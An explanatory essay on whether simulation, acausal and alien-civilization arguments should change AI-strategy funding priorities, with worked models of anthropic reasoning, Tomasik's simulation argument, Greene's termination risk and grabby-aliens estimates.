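# How much weight simulation, acausal and alien arguments should carry in AI strategy

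## The arguments and the question they raise

AI strategy is the work of deciding which problems, policies and research to put first so that the arrival of advanced AI goes well. Most of the reasoning in it concerns questions such as how soon powerful systems will come, how they might fail and what governments can do about it. A smaller part consists of exotic cosmic arguments. These are arguments that priorities on Earth depend on the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, that our choices are correlated with those of agents too far away for us ever to affect, or that alien civilizations will settle the space our descendants would otherwise have settled. They come mostly from philosophers and from people around effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good.

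Suppose a foundation plans to spend ten million dollars this year on keeping advanced AI under human control. A staff member hands the director a paper whose conclusion, if right, means that the planned research is worth a tenth of what everyone thought, or that some project nobody funds is worth a thousand times more. The director can't find a mistake in the paper, but she doesn't quite believe it either. A researcher choosing what to work on for the next five years can face the same problem, with time at stake instead of money. What should they do?

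### Expected value and the long future

The arguments rely on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis on the stranger parts of effective altruism, mentions a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The sure option has an expected value of one life and the gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000, or ten lives, so effective altruists generally take the gamble. If the gamble could save a billion lives, a chance of one in a hundred million would give it the same expected value. People dispute whether this reasoning still holds when the chance is arbitrarily small. Fanaticism is the view that it does, so that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any given finite good that is certain.

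The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the really large numbers to the debate. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains our own. It has roughly 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs something like 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds and the whole supercluster 10^38. Every century of delay therefore forgoes about 10^38 lives, or around 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom also gave a lower estimate, based on ten billion biological humans per star, of more than ten trillion lives lost for each second of delay.

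Bostrom considered and rejected this as an argument for hurrying, though it looks like one. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we can influence lasts for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by his reckoning, cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. A utilitarian, who ranks actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should therefore put safety far ahead of speed and work to reduce existential risk. This is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

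The conclusion is weaker for people who hold other ethical views. On a view that counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken about forty years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom considered that loss comparable in scale to the harm from poverty and disease. He thought extinction could still be astronomically bad on this view if some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, but someone who held the view would then have to care about speed as well as safety.

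Longtermism, the wider view that grew up around this argument, holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The strong version holds that it is the key priority. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have made a case for the strong version, and Thornley's *Summary* of that case separates a claim about which actions are best from a claim about what we ought to do. Carlsmith breaks the usual argument for longtermism into two premises. The empirical premise is that we can, in expectation, improve the lives of a very large but finite number of future people. The moral premise is that the long-term future therefore deserves the centre of our attention.

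The empirical premise needs more than a long future. Ajeya Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism. She explained why in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If humanity stays on Earth and faces the same dangers every century, preventing one catastrophe now only gains some time before the next. The case for putting existential risk first depends a good deal on a later period, probably one of space settlement, in which civilization is both huge and hard to destroy.

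AI is relevant here because many longtermists regard it as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about this risk would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes. Exotic cosmic arguments can have a similar effect without changing the estimate of AI risk, by changing what is at stake if things go wrong.

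### Crucial considerations

An argument of this kind may be what Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, called a crucial consideration, one that would overturn one's priorities rather than just adjust them if accepted. His example is a hiker with a map and a compass who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle may have been pointing anywhere, so the hiker's careful reasoning about the route is now useless.

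Bostrom worried that discoveries that could reverse a plan come in series and point in opposite directions. He called such a series a deliberation ladder, and one of his examples was whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it. It could also bring new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. But someone will build it anyway, and it is better that responsible people get there first, which is a reason to fund it after all. The responsible people are already ahead, though, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. Bostrom added several more steps and saw no reason to think the series ended where he stopped.

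He suggested several explanations for why people who try to maximize total welfare keep running into this. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and had plenty of feedback on how to do it. Nobody has experience steering a civilization over billions of years, and most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in that far future. The goal itself is also hard to state if the universe might be infinite. This seems right, and it should make the foundation's director uneasy about the paper on her desk. The paper could show that her current priorities are wrong, but it could equally be one in a series of such arguments, with later ones still to come that would change the conclusion again.

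### Three families of argument

Simulation arguments start from the possibility that advanced civilizations run many simulations containing people like us. If they do, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we probably are too. As Carlsmith puts it, either simulated beings of the relevant kinds don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated ourselves. This could weaken the case for prioritizing the long-term future. Simulating trillions of descendants would take a great deal of computing power, so a simulated humanity is less likely to have them, and helping people now looks better by comparison.

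Acausal arguments concern agents we can't affect. In acausal reasoning, a choice matters for what it indicates about those agents as well as for what it causes. If a distant agent thinks exactly as you do, your decision to cooperate is evidence that it cooperates too. A large enough universe might contain enormous numbers of agents who think at least somewhat as you do. These arguments challenge the practice of judging a plan only by its effects on our own future and by our own values.

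Arguments from alien civilizations start from the possibility that others will use the stars if we don't. Bostrom touched on this in a footnote to his 2003 paper, observing that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have colonized parts of it first. If others do colonize the stars, human extinction would leave less of the cosmos empty than his calculations assumed. That makes preventing extinction less valuable relative to making sure that whatever spreads from Earth is good.

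### Reasoning from one's own existence

The first and last of these families of arguments require an estimate of how many observers there are, and of what kinds. One unusual piece of evidence is that you exist and see what you see. Philosophers disagree about how to use this evidence, and their approaches lead to enormously different estimates.

Carlsmith opens with a case he calls God's extreme coin toss. You wake up alone in a white room. A message on the wall, which you should assume is true, says that God tossed a fair coin and created one person in a room like this if it landed heads, or a million people in such rooms if it landed tails. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

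Under the self-indication assumption, or SIA, you multiply the starting probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence. Heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 1,000,000, so the probability of heads is 1 in 1,000,001. Under the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, you multiply instead by the fraction of observers in a reference class who have your evidence. The reference class is the set of observers you could in some sense have been. If it is everyone in the white rooms, the fraction is 100% on both heads and tails, so the probability of heads stays at one half.

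Another of Carlsmith's cases shows why we can't avoid the problem by always leaving the coin at one half. God creates ten people whichever way the coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. You see that your jacket is red. That is surely evidence for tails, and under both rules the probability of heads is 1 in 11. If the nine people in blue jackets are replaced with nine chimpanzees in a jungle, the answer on SIA is still 1 in 11. On SSA it is 1 in 11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and one half if they don't, and it is hard to see what could settle whether they do.

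Carlsmith thinks SIA is the better rule, partly for this reason, though he admits it is uncomfortable. Someone who follows it can become nearly certain, by reasoning alone, of whichever theory of the cosmos implies the most observers, even when astronomical evidence points the other way. Philosophers call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, and several consider it close to decisive against SIA. Carlsmith replies that SSA has worse presumptuous results of its own.

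Both rules cause problems for longtermists. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you find that you are roughly the hundred-billionth. If the reference class is all humans, someone in your exact place makes up a thousand times larger share of the smaller total, so SSA shifts the odds a thousandfold towards a short future, which is known as the doomsday argument. SIA removes this shift because each world contains exactly one person in your place. But SIA has a doomsday argument too. One possible explanation for why we see no aliens is a "great filter", some step between dead matter and space settlement that almost nothing gets past. If the filter comes after our stage of development, more civilizations reach our stage, so there are more observers like us. SIA therefore favours the worse possibility, that the filter is still ahead of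 us. SIA plausibly also raises the probability that we live in a simulation. Taken at face value, it even makes one certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, and then the counting that defines the rule stops making sense.

### The train to crazy town

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described a disagreement among her colleagues over how far to follow reasoning like this. The group that favoured helping people and animals alive now was willing to follow careful quantitative argument fairly far, but stopped when philosophers asked it to give up every other goal to reduce existential risk. "I sometimes think of it as a train going to crazy town," she said. The near-term group gets off before the astronomical waste argument takes over, while the longtermists stay on, and there may be further stops.

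She had looked at some of those further stops, including the doomsday and simulation arguments. They made her less willing than before to commit fully to the astronomical waste argument, though they didn't convert her to any particular view. The line of thought had led her somewhere stranger than she was comfortable with, so she had more sympathy for people who had felt that way one stop earlier.

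Carlsmith suggests that longtermism may be "not weird enough" by the standards of the kind of philosophy that led to it, whereas critics usually complain that longtermists have followed philosophy too far. Someone who accepts that huge numbers can outweigh everyday priorities has already accepted most of what the next argument needs. For example, even someone who gives acausal reasoning a low probability might have to let it dominate their decisions on expected-value grounds, because a vast universe could hold so many more beings than our own future can. Whether anyone can stop at a particular point in this series of arguments without being arbitrary is contested. Carlsmith also thinks that following the arguments further doesn't lead to a final position, because the theories stop giving answers once infinities are involved.

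### Acting, studying and setting aside

The director could act on the paper by moving money, hiring different people or backing a different policy. She needn't move everything, because Bostrom advised that, since new crucial considerations keep turning up, the true change in expected value is probably smaller than it seems when a striking new argument appears. Some people are already willing to build on such arguments. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview in which our world is a simulation run for the development of humanity, so that an AI would expect reward for protecting human flourishing.

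Or she could pay for study and leave the rest of the budget alone. Bostrom leaned this way in 2014, when he recommended avoiding hasty and irrevocable moves, investing in analysis, and building up civilization's capacity to think such questions through. Carlsmith would follow the reasoning as far as it goes but mostly keep it out of high-stakes decisions, especially where it conflicts with common sense or still feels like brittle cleverness. In a later podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris 2023), he defended "wisdom longtermism", which aims at a wiser and more capable civilization that could handle these questions better than we can. He also borrowed Bostrom's comparison to digging a hole while a bulldozer is on its way. If much better thinkers are coming, human or otherwise, much of the work on these questions can wait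 for them. But the study has practical value for her only if some possible result would change how she spends the rest of the budget.

Finally, she could set the paper aside. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, responded in roughly this way to arguments in population ethics, saying "I'm not sure I want to play the philosophy game." If a set of axioms led to a terrible conclusion, he would drop the axioms. There is also a practical case for this, since attention is scarce and a foundation that reopens its whole plan for every clever paper will not finish much. The risk is that her plan might really be misdirected, and she would have chosen not to check.

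Postponing the question is also risky. Carlsmith, who favours caution, admits that waiting can mean acting far too late. If we live in a simulation, or if nearly every civilization at our stage fails soon afterwards, there may be no wiser descendants to leave the question to.

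## Models of simulation: does the long-term future still dominate?

If we live in a simulation, humanity probably has no vast future to protect, and the director's ten million dollars might do more good by helping people now. How much weight she should give this possibility depends on how likely it is and how much good each kind of spending would do inside and outside a simulation.

### Bostrom's argument

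In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom assumed that simulated people could be conscious and that a technologically mature civilization would have the computing power to run enormous numbers of them. He estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. One such computer could simulate that history at least a million times a second. He called simulations of a civilization's own past "ancestor simulations."

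Experts mostly accept the assumption about consciousness, at least in principle. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median respondent gave a 90% probability that a computer system could have subjective experience. Whether anyone could build whole populations of such minds is less certain. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad gave a probability of about 60% that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible if nothing halts technological progress in the next century.

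Given his assumptions, Bostrom concluded that at least one of these is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our stage reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

He reached this conclusion with a formula. Let p be the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, w the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, n the average number that each willing civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before maturity. An average civilization then contributes H unsimulated people and pwnH simulated ones, so the simulated share is

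pwnH / (pwnH + H) = pwn / (pwn + 1).

Suppose only one civilization in a thousand matures, only one in a thousand of those is willing to run simulations, and each of these runs a billion. Then pwn is 1,000 and the simulated share is still 99.9%. When n is this large, the share can be low only if p or w is extremely small, which gives the first two alternatives.

The last step is what Bostrom called a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and your experiences give you no evidence about whether you are one of them, your probability of being simulated should be x. The third alternative says x is close to one, so if it is true, you are almost certainly simulated.

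The formula has a flaw, which Bostrom later acknowledged and tried to patch. It assumes that civilizations that run simulations have about as many early inhabitants as those that don't. In Carlsmith's example of two civilizations, one has ten people in its early history and later runs a thousand simulations of them, while the other has a billion people and runs none. The formula puts the share of people who are simulated at 500/501, but the true share is about one in 100,000.

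### A version without the computing estimates

A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's figures rest on what we have learned about computers by studying the world around us. If that world is a simulation, the machines running it are somewhere we have never seen, and our physics may be a poor guide to them. Bostrom's simulators also save computing power by leaving out the fine structure of distant stars and of the Earth's interior. If we doubt that the stars are real, it would be odd to still trust our science about planet-sized computers.

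Carlsmith avoids this by dropping the estimates. He asks you to imagine waking in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A sign says God made nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, all in rooms like this one, and gave each a random number from 1 to 10. If you believe the sign, you should be 90% confident you're simulated. The 3 makes no difference, since a simulated person was as likely to get it as an unsimulated one. Carlsmith thinks the details of an ordinary life, such as which books are on your shelves, make no difference for the same reason.

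You can't consistently believe that most people who seem to live early in their civilization's history are simulated and also that you probably aren't. If you give a 20% probability to a world with 999,999 simulated people of this kind for every unsimulated one, you can give a probability of at most one in five million to being in that world and unsimulated. This doesn't settle how likely such a world is.

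Some philosophers would object that a person who sees real stars has better evidence than a simulated person who only seems to see them. Carlsmith admits that such a theory of evidence could block the conclusion. But he describes a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly her present experiences, each facing what looks like the same button. It would be strange for her to feel sure she was the original. That seems right, and it is hard to see why small differences between her experiences and theirs should restore her confidence.

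### Published probabilities

Bostrom at first suggested dividing one's confidence evenly among his three alternatives, which makes the chance that we are simulated about one third. In 2008 he put it at around 20%, and in more recent interviews he has declined to give a number. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested roughly 25% in 2022, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in *Analysis* that argues against giving the hypothesis much weight.

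Teruji Thomas, another philosopher, argued in 2021 that we should be nearly certain that we are simulated. Suppose you think that, if you aren't simulated, there is a 99% chance that nobody will ever simulate people like you and a 1% chance that your descendants will create a billion simulated people for every real one. By Carlsmith's limit, being simulated in a billion-to-one world must be a billion times more likely than being unsimulated in one. That makes it about ten million times more likely than the two unsimulated possibilities together, so your chance of being unsimulated is below one in ten million.

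Carlsmith replies that you chose the 1% before you had thought about simulation arguments. Once you accept the limit, you have to change something, and you can take that 1% away from being unsimulated and leave the 99% unchanged. It is also unclear which worlds to count as like ours. As Riley Harris's summary of Thomas's paper explains, our world seems to have been mostly lifeless for billions of years, and few simulators would bother to simulate all that time. Few simulations therefore qualify if we count only worlds that really have such a past, but if we also count worlds that only appear to have one, we may be ignoring evidence. So we don't seem to be forced to accept Thomas's near-certainty, though Carlsmith doesn't claim to know what our probabilities should be.

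The difference between 25% and near-certainty matters a great deal to the director. If she gives a 25% chance to being in a simulation and treats long-term work there as worthless, the expected value of that work falls by a quarter but is still astronomical. If Thomas is right, she has to divide that value by ten million or more.

A director who settles on 25% must give nearly all of the other 75% to worlds where simulated people like us are rare. Perhaps mature civilizations have little interest in simulating their ancestors, in which case the long-term future is as large as ever. Or perhaps civilizations rarely survive long enough to do it. Saad notes that the ability to create simulated minds may arrive together with AI dangerous enough to destroy its makers. That would make humanity's future smaller in expectation, but it would also be a reason to work on AI safety.

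### Counting every copy

Brian Tomasik (2016) argued in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that simulations make short-term help look better, as well as making long-term work look worse. By "future fanaticism" he meant the belief that effects on those alive now are negligible next to effects on the far future. If a million simulated copies of the director reason exactly as she does, they all make the same choices. When she buys malaria nets, children sleep under nets in a million simulated worlds as well as in the real one. But if she pays for work that will produce its benefits over a billion years, only the unsimulated director achieves anything, because the simulations will have ended.

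A simplified version of his model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the future contains R units of computing, and its inhabitants spend a fraction f of it on simulating our era, at a cost of c units per simulation. The number of simulated copies is

N = fR/c.

A long-term act raises the probability of a good future by q, and each unit of computing in that future is worth v. The act is therefore worth qRv in the one unsimulated copy and nothing in the others. A short-term act is worth s in each of the 1 + N copies. The long-term act is better by a factor of

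qRv / ((1 + N)s).

Longtermists normally rely on R being so large that nothing else matters. But N grows with R too. When there are many copies, the 1 makes almost no difference, and replacing N with fR/c gives

qRv / ((fR/c)s) = qvc / (fs).

R cancels out because a future a thousand times larger has a thousand times as much value to protect and produces a thousand times as many copies of every short-term good deed.

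Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of computing supports one human life, so v is one life, and that R is 10^38, the number of minds in Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster. Suppose also that simulating our era takes enough computing to support ten billion lives, and that the director's money could either save 1,000 lives now or raise the chance of a good future by one in a billion. With no simulations, the long-term option is worth 10^29 lives, 10^26 times as much as the short-term one.

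| Share of computing spent simulating our era (f) | Simulated copies (N) | Value of long-term act ÷ value of short-term act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10^26 |
| 10^-15 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| 10^-6 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 10^-4 | 10^24 | 100 |
| 1% | 10^26 | 1 |
| 10% | 10^27 | 0.1 |

Simulating our era with just 10^-15 of the future's computing removes half the zeros from the long-term act's advantage, but the share would have to reach 1% before the two options were equal. The result is just as sensitive to q. If the money improved the odds by one in a million instead of one in a billion, every ratio in the table would be a thousand times higher, and the long-term act would win by a factor of ten even if the future used all its computing to simulate us.

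### One copy or all of them

The derivation treats the director as choosing for all her copies at once. She could instead think of herself as one person who doesn't know which copy she is. Her chance of being the unsimulated one is then 1/(1 + N), so the long-term act has an expected value of qRv/(1 + N). The short-term act is worth s wherever she is. The ratio of the first to the second is qRv/((1 + N)s), as before. Tomasik did the calculation both ways in his fuller model and also got the same answer.

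The two methods give different results when she is unsure whether there are any simulations. Suppose she gives a 99% chance to a future with none and a 1% chance to one where f is 10^-4. If she chooses for all her copies, the ratio depends on their expected number, which is 1% of 10^24, or 10^22, so the ratio is 10,000. If she is just one person and remains 99% confident that nobody will run any simulations, the long-term act keeps 99% of its original value and the ratio stays near 10^26.

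Tomasik rejects this reply because he thinks a person's decision determines what all her copies do. SIA would also bring the second answer back to 10,000, since it gives more weight to worlds with more observers like her. But someone who accepts neither view can accept that simulations are possible and keep almost the same priorities. Most of the effect in Tomasik's argument therefore depends on a disputed view about how to make decisions or how to reason from one's own existence.

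### Tomasik's own estimate

Tomasik measures conscious experience instead of computing, and for a very large future his ratio comes to T × D / F. T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future than today. He sets it at 10^4, since a few digital minds might have feelings vastly more intense than ours. D is a discount for how hard it is to help people so far in the future. He sets it at 10^-3, with a factor of ten for the difficulty of knowing whether an act will help or harm and a factor of a hundred for the chance that later generations or AI systems will undo it. F is the share of all future experience that belongs to simulations of planets close to settling space. He guesses 10^-6, but says the share of resources spent this way could be anything from nearly 100% to less than 10^-15.

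With these inputs, long-term work is still ten million times more valuable than short-term work. Tomasik has little confidence in that figure, and other inputs could bring the ratio below one. He concludes that long-term work is probably still more valuable, but by much less than people had assumed, and he favours a mix of short-term work, long-term work and research on questions like this one.

His numbers support the long-term side more firmly than his tone suggests. T × D is 10 and F can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't fall below 10 however many simulations there are. To reverse the ranking, the director would need a lower T or D, meaning she would have to think that far-future experience matters less than he supposes or that we have even less power to steer it. People who doubt longtermism have always questioned our power to steer the far future, for reasons that don't depend on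 simulations.

### Would the simulations be like our world?

The model assumes that most simulations are short. Tomasik argues that simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take at least a planet-sized computer, so nobody would have the resources to simulate a future as large as their own. Simulators could also run many short histories with the computing power needed for one long one, and errors would build up in a history that ran for too long. These reasons are plausible, but they are still guesses about how unknown beings would use their resources.

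How long the simulation lasts matters for AI strategy. An AI catastrophe in twenty years would kill people who are alive now, so preventing it counts as short-term help in any simulation that lasts that long. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting descendants, compared with 1,000 from the director's short-term option. If the reduction is only one in a billion, it saves eight. A director persuaded by Tomasik might therefore keep funding AI safety but favour the projects that produce results soonest. However, Bostrom suggested that simulators who were short of computing power might end a simulation when its inhabitants were about to become technologically mature, which could be around the time advanced AI arrives.

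The simulations also have to contain the people whom short-term help is meant to reach. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium in which only the guests and a few passers-by exist. With the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth, a civilization could run billions of simulations with one mind each, and sending money abroad from one of those would help nobody. Tomasik doubts that single-mind simulations would be so common, because it is hard to fake other people convincingly without simulating them too. But he thinks simulations without most animals might outnumber those with them by five or twenty to one. This would reduce the value of helping animals by a similar factor, which is small compared with our uncertainty about f.

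It also matters whether anyone in the simulations faces our choices. An ancestor simulation built from patchy records would mostly contain people who never existed, and few of them would be deciding how to spend this particular ten million dollars. Tomasik's argument doesn't require a copy's whole world to match the director's, but the copy's decision-making has to be similar enough to hers that it makes the same choice. If very few simulated people meet that standard, she might still be simulated herself, and the calculation for a single person still applies. But she can no longer say that her good deeds happen 10^22 times, which was Tomasik's answer to someone who is 99% sure there are no simulations.

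Some people doubt that a million identical copies of an experience matter much more than one. They should give less weight to short-term help in simulations, and probably less to a future full of near-identical minds. Anyone who doubts that simulated people are conscious should also give less weight to both short-term help in simulations and the long-term future, since most of the lives in the largest imagined futures are digital too.

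### The risk of being switched off

Tomasik's simulators have no particular interest in what we do. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene worried that simulators might end our simulation if we ran ancestor simulations of our own or tested whether we are in one.

Greene sees a serious possibility that simulators would switch us off if we ran ancestor simulations whose inhabitants went on to run their own. All computing inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' machines, so the load would multiply with every level. Programmers today usually stop a program that behaves like this. The simulators could instead change our physics or our desires so that our simulations never ran, but such a large change would ruin the results if they wanted to learn what would have happened in real history under different conditions.

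Greene illustrates the decision with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that would run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it. He assigns a value of 1 to running the program in the real world, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to not running it. If Margaret decides to run it, the original Margaret probably did too, so she is almost certainly simulated and about to die. If she decides not to, the original probably didn't run it either, in which case there are no simulations.

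Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, recommends not running the program. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, and some of its defenders would find no stable answer here, because running the program looks more dangerous to Margaret as she becomes surer that she'll run it and safer as she becomes surer that she won't.

Nobody knows whether our own simulators, if there are any, follow Margaret's rule. Greene therefore relies on a principle he finds in ordinary science, that running an experiment is rational only if it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He says that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a catastrophe, only extreme benefits could have justified running it. He applies the same principle to tests for simulation, such as the search for signs of a computational grid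 in cosmic rays that physicists proposed in 2012. A test would tell us very little if it found nothing, and a positive result might make our history useless to whoever was studying it. Interest in such tests has continued, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, lists glitches and rounding errors in physical law among the things to look for.

Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, since he appeals only to finite losses and to a scenario that current computing practice makes somewhat plausible. The reply is fair, but he never estimates the probability that we have simulators who would react this way. He dismisses the hope that they would upload us to paradise afterwards as close to speculative theology, but the prediction that they would delete us for finding a grid in cosmic rays isn't much better supported.

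Greene's reasoning also implies that simulators are less likely to exist, a point that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* develops. Any advanced civilization that can't rule out being simulated has a selfish reason not to run conscious simulations, even without a treaty. Its own simulations might do no harm, but the simulations they led to might overload the system. If most civilizations see this, Bostrom's second alternative is probably true and we are less likely to be simulated. That lowers f in the model above. If f falls to a thousandth of its former value, long-term work becomes a thousand times better relative to short-term help. But f stays above zero as long as a few civilizations take the risk.

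Greene's concern is with simulated societies that could go on to build simulations of their own, so the practical consequences for AI projects are limited. He has no objection to heavy computing as such. Training a large AI model takes a limited and roughly predictable amount of computing, as does running a huge machine that proves theorems or even simulates billions of blissful minds. Saad discusses uses of simulation that might come close to creating the societies Greene worries about, such as running many versions of the twenty-first century to see how often nuclear war breaks out, or confining a dangerous AI system to a virtual world to find out whether it is safe to release. A laboratory that took Greene seriously could keep its test worlds small and make sure that nothing inside them could run another simulation. That would sacrifice little at present. Giving up realistic historical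 simulations permanently would be a much greater sacrifice, and Greene's case isn't strong enough to justify it yet.

Saad also describes a reason to run more simulations. If we arranged for our descendants to simulate many worlds like ours that are secretly safe from catastrophe, this would be evidence that we live in one of them. Evidential decision theory tends to favour setting up a fund to do this, while under causal decision theory it would be a waste of money. So a director who heeded Greene's warning on evidential grounds would also have to consider paying for the kind of project he warns against.

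It is hard to say how simulated beings should behave without knowing what the simulation is for, and this also complicates plans to use the idea on AI systems. Bostrom suggested that an AI with modest goals might behave well if it suspected that it was in a simulation and expected its simulators to reward good behaviour. *A testable framework for AI alignment* builds on this idea, but notes that Hanson instead advised people who suspect they are in a simulation to live more for today, be more entertaining and care less about others. The paper's proposal therefore gives the AI a specific account of what the simulators want, which the director does not have for her own world.

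## Models of alien civilizations: is preventing extinction worth less?

If aliens would settle the galaxies we leave empty, preventing human extinction does less for the long-term future than Bostrom's calculation implies. Suppose they would eventually settle nine in ten of the galaxies our descendants could have reached, and fill them with lives as good as ours. Preventing human extinction would then add only the value of the remaining tenth. Whether this is close to the truth depends on how common such aliens are and how much good they would do.

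### How common expanding civilizations might be

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent civilizations like ours from arising inside it. The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of such a civilization appearing rises with time, how long they typically take to appear, and how fast they expand.

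The first number, n, comes from the idea that evolution had to pass several hard steps between dead matter and us, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet gets through n hard steps in a time T is proportional to T^n. Earth's history gives a rough value for n. Earth can support complex life for about 5.4 billion years, and if hard steps fill that time, the wait before life first appeared and the time still left should each be about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion years are left, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues used six as a cautious middle estimate.

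If advanced life requires six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce it. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. In the model, we are here so early because grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and a civilization like ours has to appear before then or not at all.

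For the second number, Hanson and colleagues assumed that today is a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin. They inferred the third, expansion speed, from the fact that we see no such civilizations. If they expanded slowly, we would see them as huge patches in the sky. Civilizations that expand at more than half the speed of light arrive fairly soon after their light does, so one close enough for us to see would probably have taken our part of space before we evolved. With these inputs, the model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In the model, such civilizations eventually fill all of space, so our neighbours would take whatever space we left unclaimed.

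The weakest assumption is the hard-steps law, because without it we no longer look so early and a deadline has much less to explain. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers forcefully challenged it in 2025. The puzzle also requires that planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use the fact that we orbit a Sun-like star to conclude that life around the smallest stars may be uncommon, though it could continue far into the future. Hanson and colleagues had found that the puzzle goes away only if small stars are ruled out almost completely.

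Kipping left out the hard steps and asked how often expansion would have to begin for it to have filled half the universe by now. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one starting point per million galaxies is enough. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. These figures don't show whether any expansion has begun, and our own existence doesn't settle that either. On Kipping's rough calculation, SIA gives most weight to a universe that is about 63% full, while under SSA we can infer little about the rest of the universe from the fact that we live in an unfilled region.

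The empty sky is also weaker evidence against alien expansion than it looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without producing signs we would notice. So the director can't assume she knows whether the galaxies around us will stay empty.

### How others might recover 84% of our resources

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of online posts by Maxime Riché (2025), is the most detailed attempt to work out what this means for priorities. His first hypothesis, which he calls civ-saturation, is that other space-faring civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources ours would have claimed. His second, civ-similarity, is that they would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as ours would. If both are true, whether humanity founds a space-faring civilization matters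 much less than how good that civilization is.

To test the first hypothesis, Riché took existing estimates of the density of expanding civilizations and worked out, for each density, what share of our resources would go unclaimed if we disappeared. The share ranges from all of them, if civilizations are so rare that no other could reach our region, to almost none, if they are common and neighbours would take our place. He then averaged over the possible densities, and the result depends very heavily on how one weights them.

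Suppose that two universes are equally likely. In the empty one, our descendants could claim 100 galaxies, and nobody else would ever come. In the crowded one, neighbours would limit them to 10, and would take all 10 if we died out. The director, thinking only about what she can affect, expects our civilization to claim 55 galaxies on average. If we died out, others would claim an average of 5 of those, or 9%.

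Suppose the crowded universe contains 100 exact copies of her for every one in the empty universe. If she thinks of herself as choosing for all of them, 1,000 galaxies are at stake in the crowded universe and 100 in the empty one. Others recover 1,000 of the 1,100 galaxies, or 91%. She has changed only how she counts and has learned nothing new about aliens.

Riché's 84% comes from counting copies in this way. He measured areas on a graph of simulation results from Tristan Cook's 2022 replication and extension of the grabby aliens model, and found that about 16% of our resources would go unclaimed without us. Lukas Finnveden's more conservative 2019 estimates put the recovered share at 64%. The weights don't grow without limit as the universe gets more crowded, because an exact copy of us has to see an empty sky, and few civilizations in a very crowded universe would see one.

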